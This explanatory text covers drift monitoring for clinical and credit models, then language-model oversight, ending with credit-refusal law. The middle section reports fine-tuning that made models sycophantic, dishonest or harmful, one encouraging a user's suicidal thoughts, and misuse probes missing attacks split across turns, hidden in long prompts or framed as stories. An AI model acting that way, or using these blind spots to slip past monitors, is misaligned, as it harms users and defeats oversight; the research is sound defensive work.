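Mougan and colleagues compared their detector with other methods in two experiments. In the first, they gradually raised the correlation between two simulated inputs. In the second, they trained a model to predict income using data on white Americans, then tested it on data with a growing share of people from another ethnic group. The table shows the correlation between each method's reading and the size of the change, where 1 is perfect. The models were boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.

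| Method | Rising correlation | Growing new group |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift detector | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Distance between the distributions of scores | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Classifier trained on scores | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Classifier trained on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| KS test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The detector did well in both experiments. The KS test was useless in the first but matched the detector in the second. Comparing scores, which is simpler and requires no attributions, came close to the detector both times. On these results, greater sensitivity is a weak reason to monitor attributions. A better reason is that they help identify the inputs responsible. The figures don't show how often each method would raise a false alarm, or whether the model's predictions got worse.

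A third experiment tested whether the detector could identify those inputs. The team trained a model on Californians in 2014 to predict who earned more than $50,000, then applied it to people in several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. Attributions for California in 2018 were closest to those for the reference data, and those for Puerto Rico were furthest away, mainly because of place of birth. In the 2023 preprint, Mougan and colleagues made the same comparison for a model that predicted commutes of more than 20 minutes. Puerto Rico again differed most, but mainly because of citizenship status. The two models used the same population's data differently, which a test on inputs alone wouldn't show.

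The AUROC also depends on the models involved, so a hospital can't copy another hospital's alarm limit. On one dataset, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 across different kinds of predictive model and classifier. Decision trees only one or two levels deep showed almost no shift.

Mougan and colleagues say that their method can't detect concept drift or predict how much accuracy a model will lose. A new group of patients may produce a large explanation shift while the model predicts their outcomes accurately.

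### Dividing the error among the inputs

Once outcomes arrive, attributions can also help locate concept drift. *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2020) describes a test on hospital scheduling with records of 147,000 procedures. The 2019 preprint, *Explainable AI for Trees*, says the model predicted how long each patient would spend in the operating room. The records ran from June 2012 to May 2016, and the team trained the model on the first year and ran it on the next three as if the hospital were using it.

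Lundberg and colleagues divided the model's error among the inputs instead of its prediction. They measured the error, or loss, as

loss = (actual time − predicted time)²

An input gets a negative share of the loss if it improves the prediction and a positive share if it makes the prediction worse. The team plotted each input's share over time.

One plot was for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Suppose the model predicts that a procedure will take 100 minutes without this diagnosis and 160 minutes with it. If the procedure takes 160 minutes, including the diagnosis cuts the squared-error loss from 3,600 to 0. If better equipment shortens the procedure to 110 minutes, including the diagnosis raises the loss from 100 to 2,500. An ordinary attribution, which explains the prediction instead of the loss, would be 60 minutes in both cases.

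The records showed a similar pattern, in which the diagnosis improved predictions at first, then became less useful and eventually made them worse. The plot revealed this concept drift and showed where to look for its cause. The team traced it to changes in technology and staffing, which had altered how long it took to treat the condition by ablation, a procedure that scars small areas of heart tissue.

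A second plot revealed a data fault that nobody had known about. The error attributed to general anaesthesia jumped soon after the simulated deployment began, because a temporary configuration problem in the electronic records had affected some procedures. The team planted a third fault by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 about two-thirds of the way through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the plot for room 6 showed clearly when it began.

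These are good examples of what such plots can expose, although the team found both real problems in old records and no hospital had relied on the model. The plots also require true outcomes. A hospital knows the length of an operation the same day but has to wait a month to learn whether the patient was readmitted. It could run the explanation shift detector every week and divide the error among the inputs once the outcomes are known.

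A team can also train a second model on recent cases with known outcomes and compare its attributions with the first model's. Mougan and colleagues tried this on simulated data in which the effects of two inputs had swapped. The distributions of inputs, outcomes and scores stayed the same, but the attributions differed. On real data, retraining alone can change attributions, so the team should first check how much attributions differ between two models trained on data from the same period.

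### A readmission system and its alert limits

Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, sets out a current design for this kind of monitoring. The system predicts 30-day readmission from 26 inputs and calculates SHAP values for each patient. Adisa developed it on 415,231 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The best model had an AUROC of 0.696. The design includes these limits:

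| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Time the system is available | At least 99.9% |
| Response time for predictions and for explanations | 99% within 200 milliseconds |
| Errors | At most 0.1% |
| Drift in predictions | 2 standard deviations over 30 days |
| Drift in inputs | Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.05 |

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. For a yes-or-no input that starts at 50% "yes", a divergence of 0.05 corresponds to a rise to about 66%. For an input with a bell-shaped distribution, the same divergence means the average has shifted by about a third of a standard deviation.

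No hospital has used the system live. Adisa says the limits have not yet been tested in practice, so nobody knows how many alarms they would produce or how many of those would matter. Adisa plans a pilot.

The drift limits cover inputs and predictions but not attributions. They also don't account for how much the model uses each input. The same limit applies to earlier admissions and to having Medicare insurance, although the SHAP value for earlier admissions is, on average, about 300 times as large. The system already calculates SHAP values, so adding an explanation shift check would take little extra work.

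Some designs in other fields monitor a model's explanations. *Hybrid MLOps framework for automated lifecycle management of adaptive phishing detection models* tracks changes in SHAP values alongside three tests for drift. *FMMO* (2026) combines SHAP monitoring with checks on the inputs and on the model as a whole.

### How monitoring produces false alarms

With few cases, the detector's AUROC can be well above 0.5 by chance. If nothing has changed, 95% of results will fall within these ranges:

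| Test cases from each period | AUROC with no shift |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

An AUROC of 0.55 could easily be due to chance with 100 cases from each period, but with 10,000 it almost certainly reflects a real shift. A real shift can still be too small to matter. An AUROC of 0.52 could mean that one input's attributions have moved by 7% of their standard deviation, which hardly justifies an investigation. The hospital therefore needs to decide both how large a shift is worth acting on and how sure it wants to be that the shift is real.

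Fixed limits for input drift have the same problem. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* compares 177 earlier infections with 93 later ones using the Population Stability Index, which sorts an input's values into bins and compares the share of cases in each. The study counts an index above 0.20 as substantial drift. With samples this small, an input sorted into ten bins would exceed 0.20 by chance about one time in five, even if its distribution had not changed. A yes-or-no input, which has only two bins, would almost never exceed it by chance.

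Repeated testing adds more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every week, will produce between two and three false alarms a year on average, and the chance of at least one is 93%. If the team tests each of Adisa's 26 inputs separately every week, it can expect about 68 a year. Testing all the attributions together with one classifier avoids most of these. With a single weekly test, the team could also wait for two alarms in a row before acting. This would cut false alarms to about one every eight years if the weeks were independent, but the team would also respond to real problems a week later.

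Some variation is normal even when a model is working. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model's AUROC for predicting which emergency patients would be admitted varied between 0.844 and 0.887 in a simulation with a six-year test period. The best way to set a limit is to run the detector on past weeks when the model was working well and see how high the readings went. Where illness is seasonal, the team should compare January with earlier Januaries.

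Researchers can also mistake false alarms for early warnings. *A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI* reports that SHAP values changed two time windows before accuracy fell, and presents this as the first quantitative evidence that explanations drift before performance does. But accuracy fell in window 5, the same window in which the researchers introduced the drift, so the drift can't have caused the change in SHAP values in window 3. The study also trained a new model for each window, which can change attributions by itself.

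### From investigation to retraining

A hospital should decide in advance what it will do when the detector raises an alarm. It could use a ladder of four responses:

| Response | When it fits | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The shift is real and large enough to matter | Compares the model's inputs with patients' records and finds out when the change began |
| Restrict use | Some scores may be wrong | Hides the scores of affected patients, so that nurses decide without them |
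| Roll back | The trouble began with an update | Returns to the last working version of the model or data feed |
| Retrain | The patients or their care have changed | Fits the model to recent outcomes, tests it and chooses new reference data |

The hospital can take these steps out of order. If a wrong score could harm someone that day, it should restrict use of the model first and investigate afterwards.

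In the example of the pharmacy software that counts medicines twice, the detector gives an AUROC of 0.75 at the end of the first week and flags medicines. An analyst compares 20 patients' records with their medicine charts and finds every drug listed twice. The hospital hides the scores of patients discharged since the update, returns to the old data feed, recalculates about 230 scores and enters the fault in its hazard log. The model doesn't need retraining because nothing was wrong with it.

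Retraining too soon can make a model worse. *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics* recommends retraining a blood glucose model immediately when its average error over seven days rises more than 20% above normal, and lists a replaced sensor among the possible causes. A quick response makes sense because glucose forecasts can be checked within hours, but if the new sensor is faulty, retraining will fit the model to wrong readings. Attributions can help the team choose the right fix. *DriftGuard* (2026), which describes a system for supply-chain forecasts, reports that changes in SHAP values identified the causes of drift and guided the response better than forecast errors alone.

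The closure of the nursing service calls for a different response. The detector's AUROC stays near 0.5, so the data team has to wait for outcomes. It would need outcomes for about 200 patients with scores near 26% to have an 80% chance of detecting that their readmission rate had risen to 35%. Rolling back the model wouldn't help, because the earlier version also learned from patients who had the service. Until it has enough outcomes to retrain the model, the hospital could review every patient with repeated admissions, whatever their score. The hospital could start these reviews months earlier if someone told the data team that the service was closing.

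## Reading the internal states of language models for early warning

The readmission model has a short list of named inputs, so a data team can give each one a share of the score and follow the shares from month to month. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the hospital uses one to draft replies to patients' messages, a missed follow-up no longer has its own column. One patient may write "I couldn't make it on Tuesday" and another "nobody told me about the clinic". Software can still give each word a share, but "Tuesday" may matter in one message and not in the next, so the shares are hard to compare across patients. The output is also a whole reply, so there is no single score to divide. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, add that methods such as SHAP don't reveal the computations inside the model.

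Researchers measure the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. These readings mostly concern model risk. They may show, before anyone sees a bad reply, that a model is about to help with something harmful or that further training has changed its behaviour.

### Activations, directions and probes

At each layer, a language model has a separate list of activations for every token, often thousands of numbers long. A single number is hard to interpret, but many concepts seem to correspond to a direction, a second list of the same length that gives each activation a weight. The reading is the projection of the activations h onto the direction v:

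reading = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

With only two numbers, activations of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.8, 0.6) give a reading of 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.

A linear probe turns a sum of this kind into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

This is logistic regression with activations as the inputs. Developers run the model on texts with and without the concept, then choose the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups. If w · h + b is 0, the probability is 50%, and if it is 3, the probability is 95%.

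Probes need labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. Sparse features don't. A model stores more concepts than it has activations, so one activation may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a small second network, rewrites the activations as a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, then rebuilds the original from it:

z = ReLU(W h + b), h′ = D z

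ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W and D are tables of weights. Training minimises

‖h − h′‖² + α × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term keeps the rebuilt activations close to the originals, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. Ideally, each entry then stands for one concept. A language model can label an entry based on the texts that activate it most. Tatsat and Shater illustrate this with a question about the capital of France activating entries for the Eiffel Tower, the French flag and wine.

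### Persona vectors

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a way to find the direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. They called these directions persona vectors. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies it to altruism in a small model:

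1. Collect pairs of answers to the same question, one meant to show the trait and one meant to show its opposite.
2. Have another language model rate each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. Keep the pairs in which the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores less.
3. Average the activations over all the tokens in each answer.
4. Subtract the second average from the first, then average the differences over all pairs.

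Developers can use the result to check a model after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They ask the model the same neutral questions before and after, and compare the projections. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic team found that the shift in projections correlated strongly with how much the model then displayed the trait. The team also proposed projecting the training examples to flag suspicious data before training.

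Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried this on data that look harmless, fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems. As the answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. Readings for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism also rose, and they were already visible in the training data.

The team then taught the model false versions of 12 facts, one at a time. Two filters that read the data as text flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, although they caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. But persona vectors gave higher readings for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness on the false data than on matching true data.

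But the readings didn't show which data would cause more misalignment. One version of each dataset came from telling the model to assert the falsehood, and another from describing a world in which it was true. The first caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, yet both versions had similar readings. The method also covers only the traits someone chose in advance, eight in this study. A developer could reasonably use it to pick out data for a person to inspect, but a normal reading doesn't show that a dataset is safe.

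#### Steering during training, and its side effects

A developer who finds a problem can remove the data or try preventative steering. Preventative steering adds the trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning, so that the model can fit the data without building the trait into its weights. The developer then removes the vector before deploying the model.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models with data that encourage sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, fine-tuning raised scores for these traits from 4–34% to 89–100% on the paper's scale. Even the strongest steering left hallucination at 70% or more on every model. Scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed.

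Refusals of harmful requests changed much more. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of attacks on a standard test fell from 61% to 22% in one model and from 91% to 6% in another. This improvement was unintended, and the steering may partly have undone damage from the hallucination data, which seem to have weakened refusals. With the sycophancy vector, attacks on the first model succeeded slightly more often (11.9%, up from 8.2%), and the other model's compliance with unsafe prompts on a different test rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise, but a team that checked only the target trait and general knowledge would have missed the large changes.

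### Catching drift during a conversation

In *The Assistant Axis*, a later study with Anthropic co-authors, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) read models' internal states and acted on the readings. They had three models answer questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and demon, and also as themselves. For each model, they subtracted the average activations across the roles from the average when the model answered as itself. This gave a direction in the model's activations, and a high reading along it means the model is behaving like its ordinary assistant self.

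They then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Readings stayed in the normal range when the user wanted help with code or writing, but fell when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reading, so one message can matter more than a slow build-up over many messages.

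A low reading indicates a higher risk of harm, but it is an imprecise predictor. In another test, the correlation between the reading in a model's first reply and its rate of harmful second replies was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the reading accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Models playing a demon gave more harmful replies than models playing an angel, even though their readings were similar. High readings were very rarely followed by harm.

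The intervention, activation capping, stops the reading from falling below a limit τ:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1 and the limit is 10, a reading of 12 stays at 12 and a reading of 7 rises to 10. Lu and colleagues set the limit at the 25th percentile of their earlier readings and applied it in several layers at once. On prompts designed to draw a model into a harmful character, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Capping also reduced the problem in one simulated conversation where a model had drifted into encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

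The team chose the layers and the limit based on results from these tests, so the gain may be smaller on new prompts. Many harmful replies would also remain. If 80% of such prompts had worked before, about 32% would still work.

A reading can also correlate with a behaviour without measuring its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) distinguishes projections, which are evidence of association, from interventions, which can provide evidence of causation. There is some causal evidence for the assistant direction, because pushing activations towards it made harmful replies less common and pushing them away made such replies slightly more common. A correlation is enough for a warning, but capping works only if the direction affects what the model does.

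### The Barclays monitor

Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, quantitative analysts at Barclays, have applied these methods to finance. *Beyond the black box* (Bochman, 2026) summarises three of their experiments from a talk by Tatsat. In the first, they strengthened a "credit risk" feature while a model rated the sentiment of financial sentences, and its ratings moved closer to those of human annotators. In the second, they used about 200 features activated by news headlines to predict whether prices would rise or fall. The third was a proposed check that would make a finance chatbot look for sources before replying if few finance features were active while it answered a financial question. Tatsat presented the work as early-stage.

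*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) presents a method for monitoring AI agents, which are language models that act by calling outside tools such as a market database or a payment system. The method reads sparse features from the model's internal states just before each step. One probe estimates whether the step needs a tool, and another rates the next tool action as low, medium or high risk. Looking up a balance sheet is low risk, while logging in or sending a message outside the company is high risk. Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on recorded agent tasks from NVIDIA and tested them on two open models.

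For the better of the two models, the first probe classified 75.3% of steps correctly. It flagged 760 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool and wrongly flagged 225 of the 966 that didn't. In a replay of recorded tasks, the model skipped about a third of the tool calls it should have made, and the probe flagged roughly three quarters of those omissions.

The risk probe was 90.3% accurate, but a probe that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8%, because 876 of the 987 actions in the test were low risk. A more useful measure is how many high-risk actions it identified, which was 49 of 69. It rated 17 of the other 20 as low risk, which is too many for a bank to let the probe approve payments by itself.

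Probes on the raw activations were more accurate on the same data. Tatsat and Shater kept the sparse features because an auditor can use them to see what set off a warning. In one model, for example, the main features behind the risk ratings concerned passwords and logins. Removing the ten most important features changed the first probe's answer in 4 of 10 test steps. This shows what the probe relies on, but Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that it doesn't show what makes the model call a tool.

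The only financial test of the 2026 method is one recorded conversation, which Tatsat and Shater offer as an illustration. The estimated need for a tool was 88% when the user asked for Tesla's income statement and 20% for a follow-up that needed no new data. They "envisage" a monitor that would pause risky actions or send them for approval, but they don't report one in use at Barclays. A bank could build one only around a model whose activations it can read. With a closed model, it has to rely on the provider, as the post *rogue ai agents and the call for white box monitoring* points out.

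### Probes in Gemini

Google has put probes into its Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind that deployment. The tests compared probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a language model monitor that reads the prompt as text.

| | Simple linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
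|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averages its score over all the tokens. If 50 tokens of an attack each score 10 and 900,000 harmless tokens score 0, the average is only 0.0006. The improved probe scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. Both probes were trained only on shorter prompts, so a test on prompts of similar length would have hidden most of the difference between them.

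When attacks are rare, most of the improved probe's alerts will be false, as happens with alerts on a hospital ward. If 100 in every million prompts are short attacks, the probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues therefore let the probe decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. When Flash judged 8% of cases, the combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, and a combination could achieve a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. The error rates come from test sets, and live traffic may differ. Attackers who keep adapting their prompts can still get through.

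### Reading activations or reading the text

Flash had a lower weighted error than the improved probe, but another laboratory got the opposite result. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Reflection AI's model Beam. When both methods were set to flag at most 5% of a challenging set of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. Running the probe on one extra graphics processor slowed the system's output by 0.6%.

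The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages. The same AI judge labelled the training and test passages, which may have favoured the probe, since it had learned that judge's standards. The two studies also used different models and attacks, so they don't show whether activations or text are better in general.

Timing is a clearer advantage. The Beam probe updates its score at every token, so it can raise an alarm partway through a request or a reply, before the agent acts. Alfano and colleagues replayed a set of attacks and estimated that the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting every attack flagged by the end of the reply as blocked. Some of those flags may come too late to withhold the first part of a reply.

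Text monitors are easier than probes to extend to a new danger, because a developer can describe the danger in a sentence instead of collecting labelled examples. They can also check a closed model without access to its internal states. But they may miss a problem that doesn't show in the text, as the filters did with the false facts.

### When the model changes

A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, which can change when the model is updated. Tatsat and Shater warn that sparse features may change meaning between model versions. Persona vectors may remain useful for longer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds them informative at different points in training and after later training stages, though for only four traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether its map of traits still holds after fine-tuning.

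Developers could instead look for every feature that changed after an update, but most changes would be false alarms. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) sorted the features that rose or fell most after harmful fine-tuning. Most were unrelated to alignment and reflected things like conversation structure. Among the rest, features for manipulation and sarcasm had strengthened, while those for refusal and empathetic language had weakened.

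It is safer to keep a fixed set of harmful and harmless conversations and run the probe on them after every update. If detection drops, the developer should use the same graduated responses as for explanation shift. For example, if the probe caught 91 of 100 planted attacks before the update and catches 70 of them afterwards, the developer can send more conversations to the text monitor while refitting the probe, or return to the earlier version of the model.

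## Reasons owed to people and records owed to regulators

Nurses, data teams and developers use explanations inside the organisation that runs the model. Rejected loan applicants and the lender's regulators are outside it. They may get the same attribution as the lender's staff, written as a sentence for the applicant or filed in a report for the regulator, but they need it for different purposes.

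### One refusal, three statements

Suppose a lender scores applicants out of 100, where higher is better, and lends to anyone who gets at least 60. A 23-year-old applicant gets 52, mainly because her credit history is only eight months long. The lender could make three kinds of statement about her case:

| Statement | Example | It is false if |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Your credit history is short." | Other factors explain the low score |
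| Advice | "Pay off your credit card, then apply again." | She does so and the lender still refuses |
| Safety evidence | "People with short histories default as often as the model predicts." | Repayment records show otherwise |

The reason is true but useless as advice, because all she can do about a short history is wait. Paying off her card might add the missing 8 points, even though card debt wasn't the main reason for the refusal. Neither the reason nor the card advice shows that the model is right about people with short histories. To check that, the lender needs repayment records, which it doesn't have for people it refused. It may have to lend to some applicants just below the pass mark to see whether they repay.

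Lenders can easily confuse the reason for a refusal with advice on how to get approved. Günther and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 because her account balance of $4,000 is too low, and suggests that she raise it to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year and save it, which will take two years. By then her age and income will also have changed, and the bank's model may produce another refusal. If it does, the advice will have failed, as recourse often can, even though the bank gave a true reason for the first refusal.

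### Specific reasons under American law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives lenders 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of their decision. A lender that refuses a consumer must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

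The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with creditworthiness (the commentary's example is the age of a car). Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without advising the applicant what to do about it.

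#### How the baseline changes the reason

The commentary doesn't require any one method for choosing reasons, but it describes two that are acceptable. Both look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average of all applicants. With invented figures for the 23-year-old:

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
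|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 8 | 17 | 18 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 19 | 28 |
| Payment record | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Time in current job | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 52 | 61 | 73 |

Compared with people who only just got a loan, the refused applicant loses 9 points on credit history and 4 on debts. Compared with all applicants, she loses 10 on credit history and 13 on debts, so the main reason for the refusal changes from credit history to debts. The first comparison seems closer to her question of why others got a loan and she didn't. But both factors matter in either comparison, so the lender should disclose both.

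In a scorecard like this, where the points add up, each difference is an interventional Shapley value with that group as the baseline. A lender with a black-box model has no separate points to compare, but it can calculate Shapley values against either group. The commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar", but gives no way to judge similarity for a black box. The conditional method is risky here because it can credit inputs the model doesn't use, and the lender may cite only factors it scored.

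The lender also has to turn inputs into phrases an applicant can understand. Suppose a model has ten inputs about credit card use, each of which lowers an applicant's score by 1.5 points, while her short history lowers it by 9. If the lender ranks the inputs one by one, a list of four reasons may include none of the ten. Together they lower her score by 15 points, so a list without card use would omit the largest reason.

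### Enforcement in late 2026

The duty to give specific reasons still stands, but the CFPB has withdrawn guidance on how it applies to AI. Under a 2023 circular, lenders using AI couldn't rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if the listed reasons weren't accurate and specific. The agency withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). This didn't change the regulation that the circulars interpret. The withdrawals were not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

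Liput (2026) writes in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the agency issued a new circular, 2026-03, on 5 May 2026, restating that lenders who use machine-learning models must give accurate reasons for adverse actions. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management services to lenders, and his description of the circular closely resembles the withdrawn circular 2022-03. A lender should confirm that the new circular exists before citing it, though the duty applies either way.

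Changes to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 matter more for fairness. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), they eliminate the "effects test", which could make lenders liable for neutral-looking practices that disadvantaged a protected group more than others. They also narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for particular groups. Two days later, the CFPB removed references to such unequal effects from its baseline examination procedures (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026).

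A lender that refuses someone because of their rental history must still tell them that. But if that factor excludes one ethnic group far more than others, CFPB examiners following the new procedures have less reason to ask why. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in this way. Even a truthful notice doesn't reveal the disparity to the applicant, because she sees only her own case.

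The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the changes on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The watchdog group Better Markets has criticised another regulator, the OCC, which supervises national banks. It says the OCC's AI framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

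Some states are adding duties of their own. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This would help an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment, because a reason such as "payment record" might not be enough for her to spot the mistake.

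### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

Europeans have a right to information about fully automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, and she wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached it.

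The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

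That suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the court didn't require counterfactuals. A counterfactual can also explain a score without giving useful advice. "You would have passed if you were ten years older" shows her how the score works, but she can't act on it.

Companies often object that an explanation would give away trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to such information.

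### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service, from deployers, who use it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both a provider and a deployer.

| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights throughout the system's life |
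| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance after release, following a written plan |
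| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to an affected person who asks |

In the EU AI Act, only Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when a member of staff made the final decision using the system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

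Article 86 also covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes credit scoring and several uses in education. A sepsis alert regulated as a medical device generally isn't on it. Articles 13 and 14 would still require that hospital staff have enough information to interpret the alert, but the patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

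None of these articles prescribes SHAP, counterfactuals or any other method. Under Article 13, the instructions should describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable". Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as one thing that can help the people overseeing a system. A bank with a readable scorecard might meet both without explanation software, while a bank that uses SHAP charts with a black-box model might still fail if its loan officers can't interpret the charts. Günther and colleagues argue that explanation cards could help providers meet some of these duties.

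#### When the duties apply

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) lists delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision among the reasons. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

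Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, 2026). The amended Act also lets the European Commission limit some of the requirements for such products where existing product law gives equal or better protection.

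Articles 72 and 86 are outside the postponed sections, so they appear to apply from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But both concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would probably face a dispute over whether it applied yet. The GDPR right is safer if the decision was fully automated.

### A hazard log for a sepsis model

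Regulators and safety officers also need records that cover many cases. In England, two NHS standards govern the safety of health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how the team is controlling it and the supporting evidence. They also require a clinical safety case, which is the argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. Neither standard specifies what evidence about a model's explanations these documents should include.

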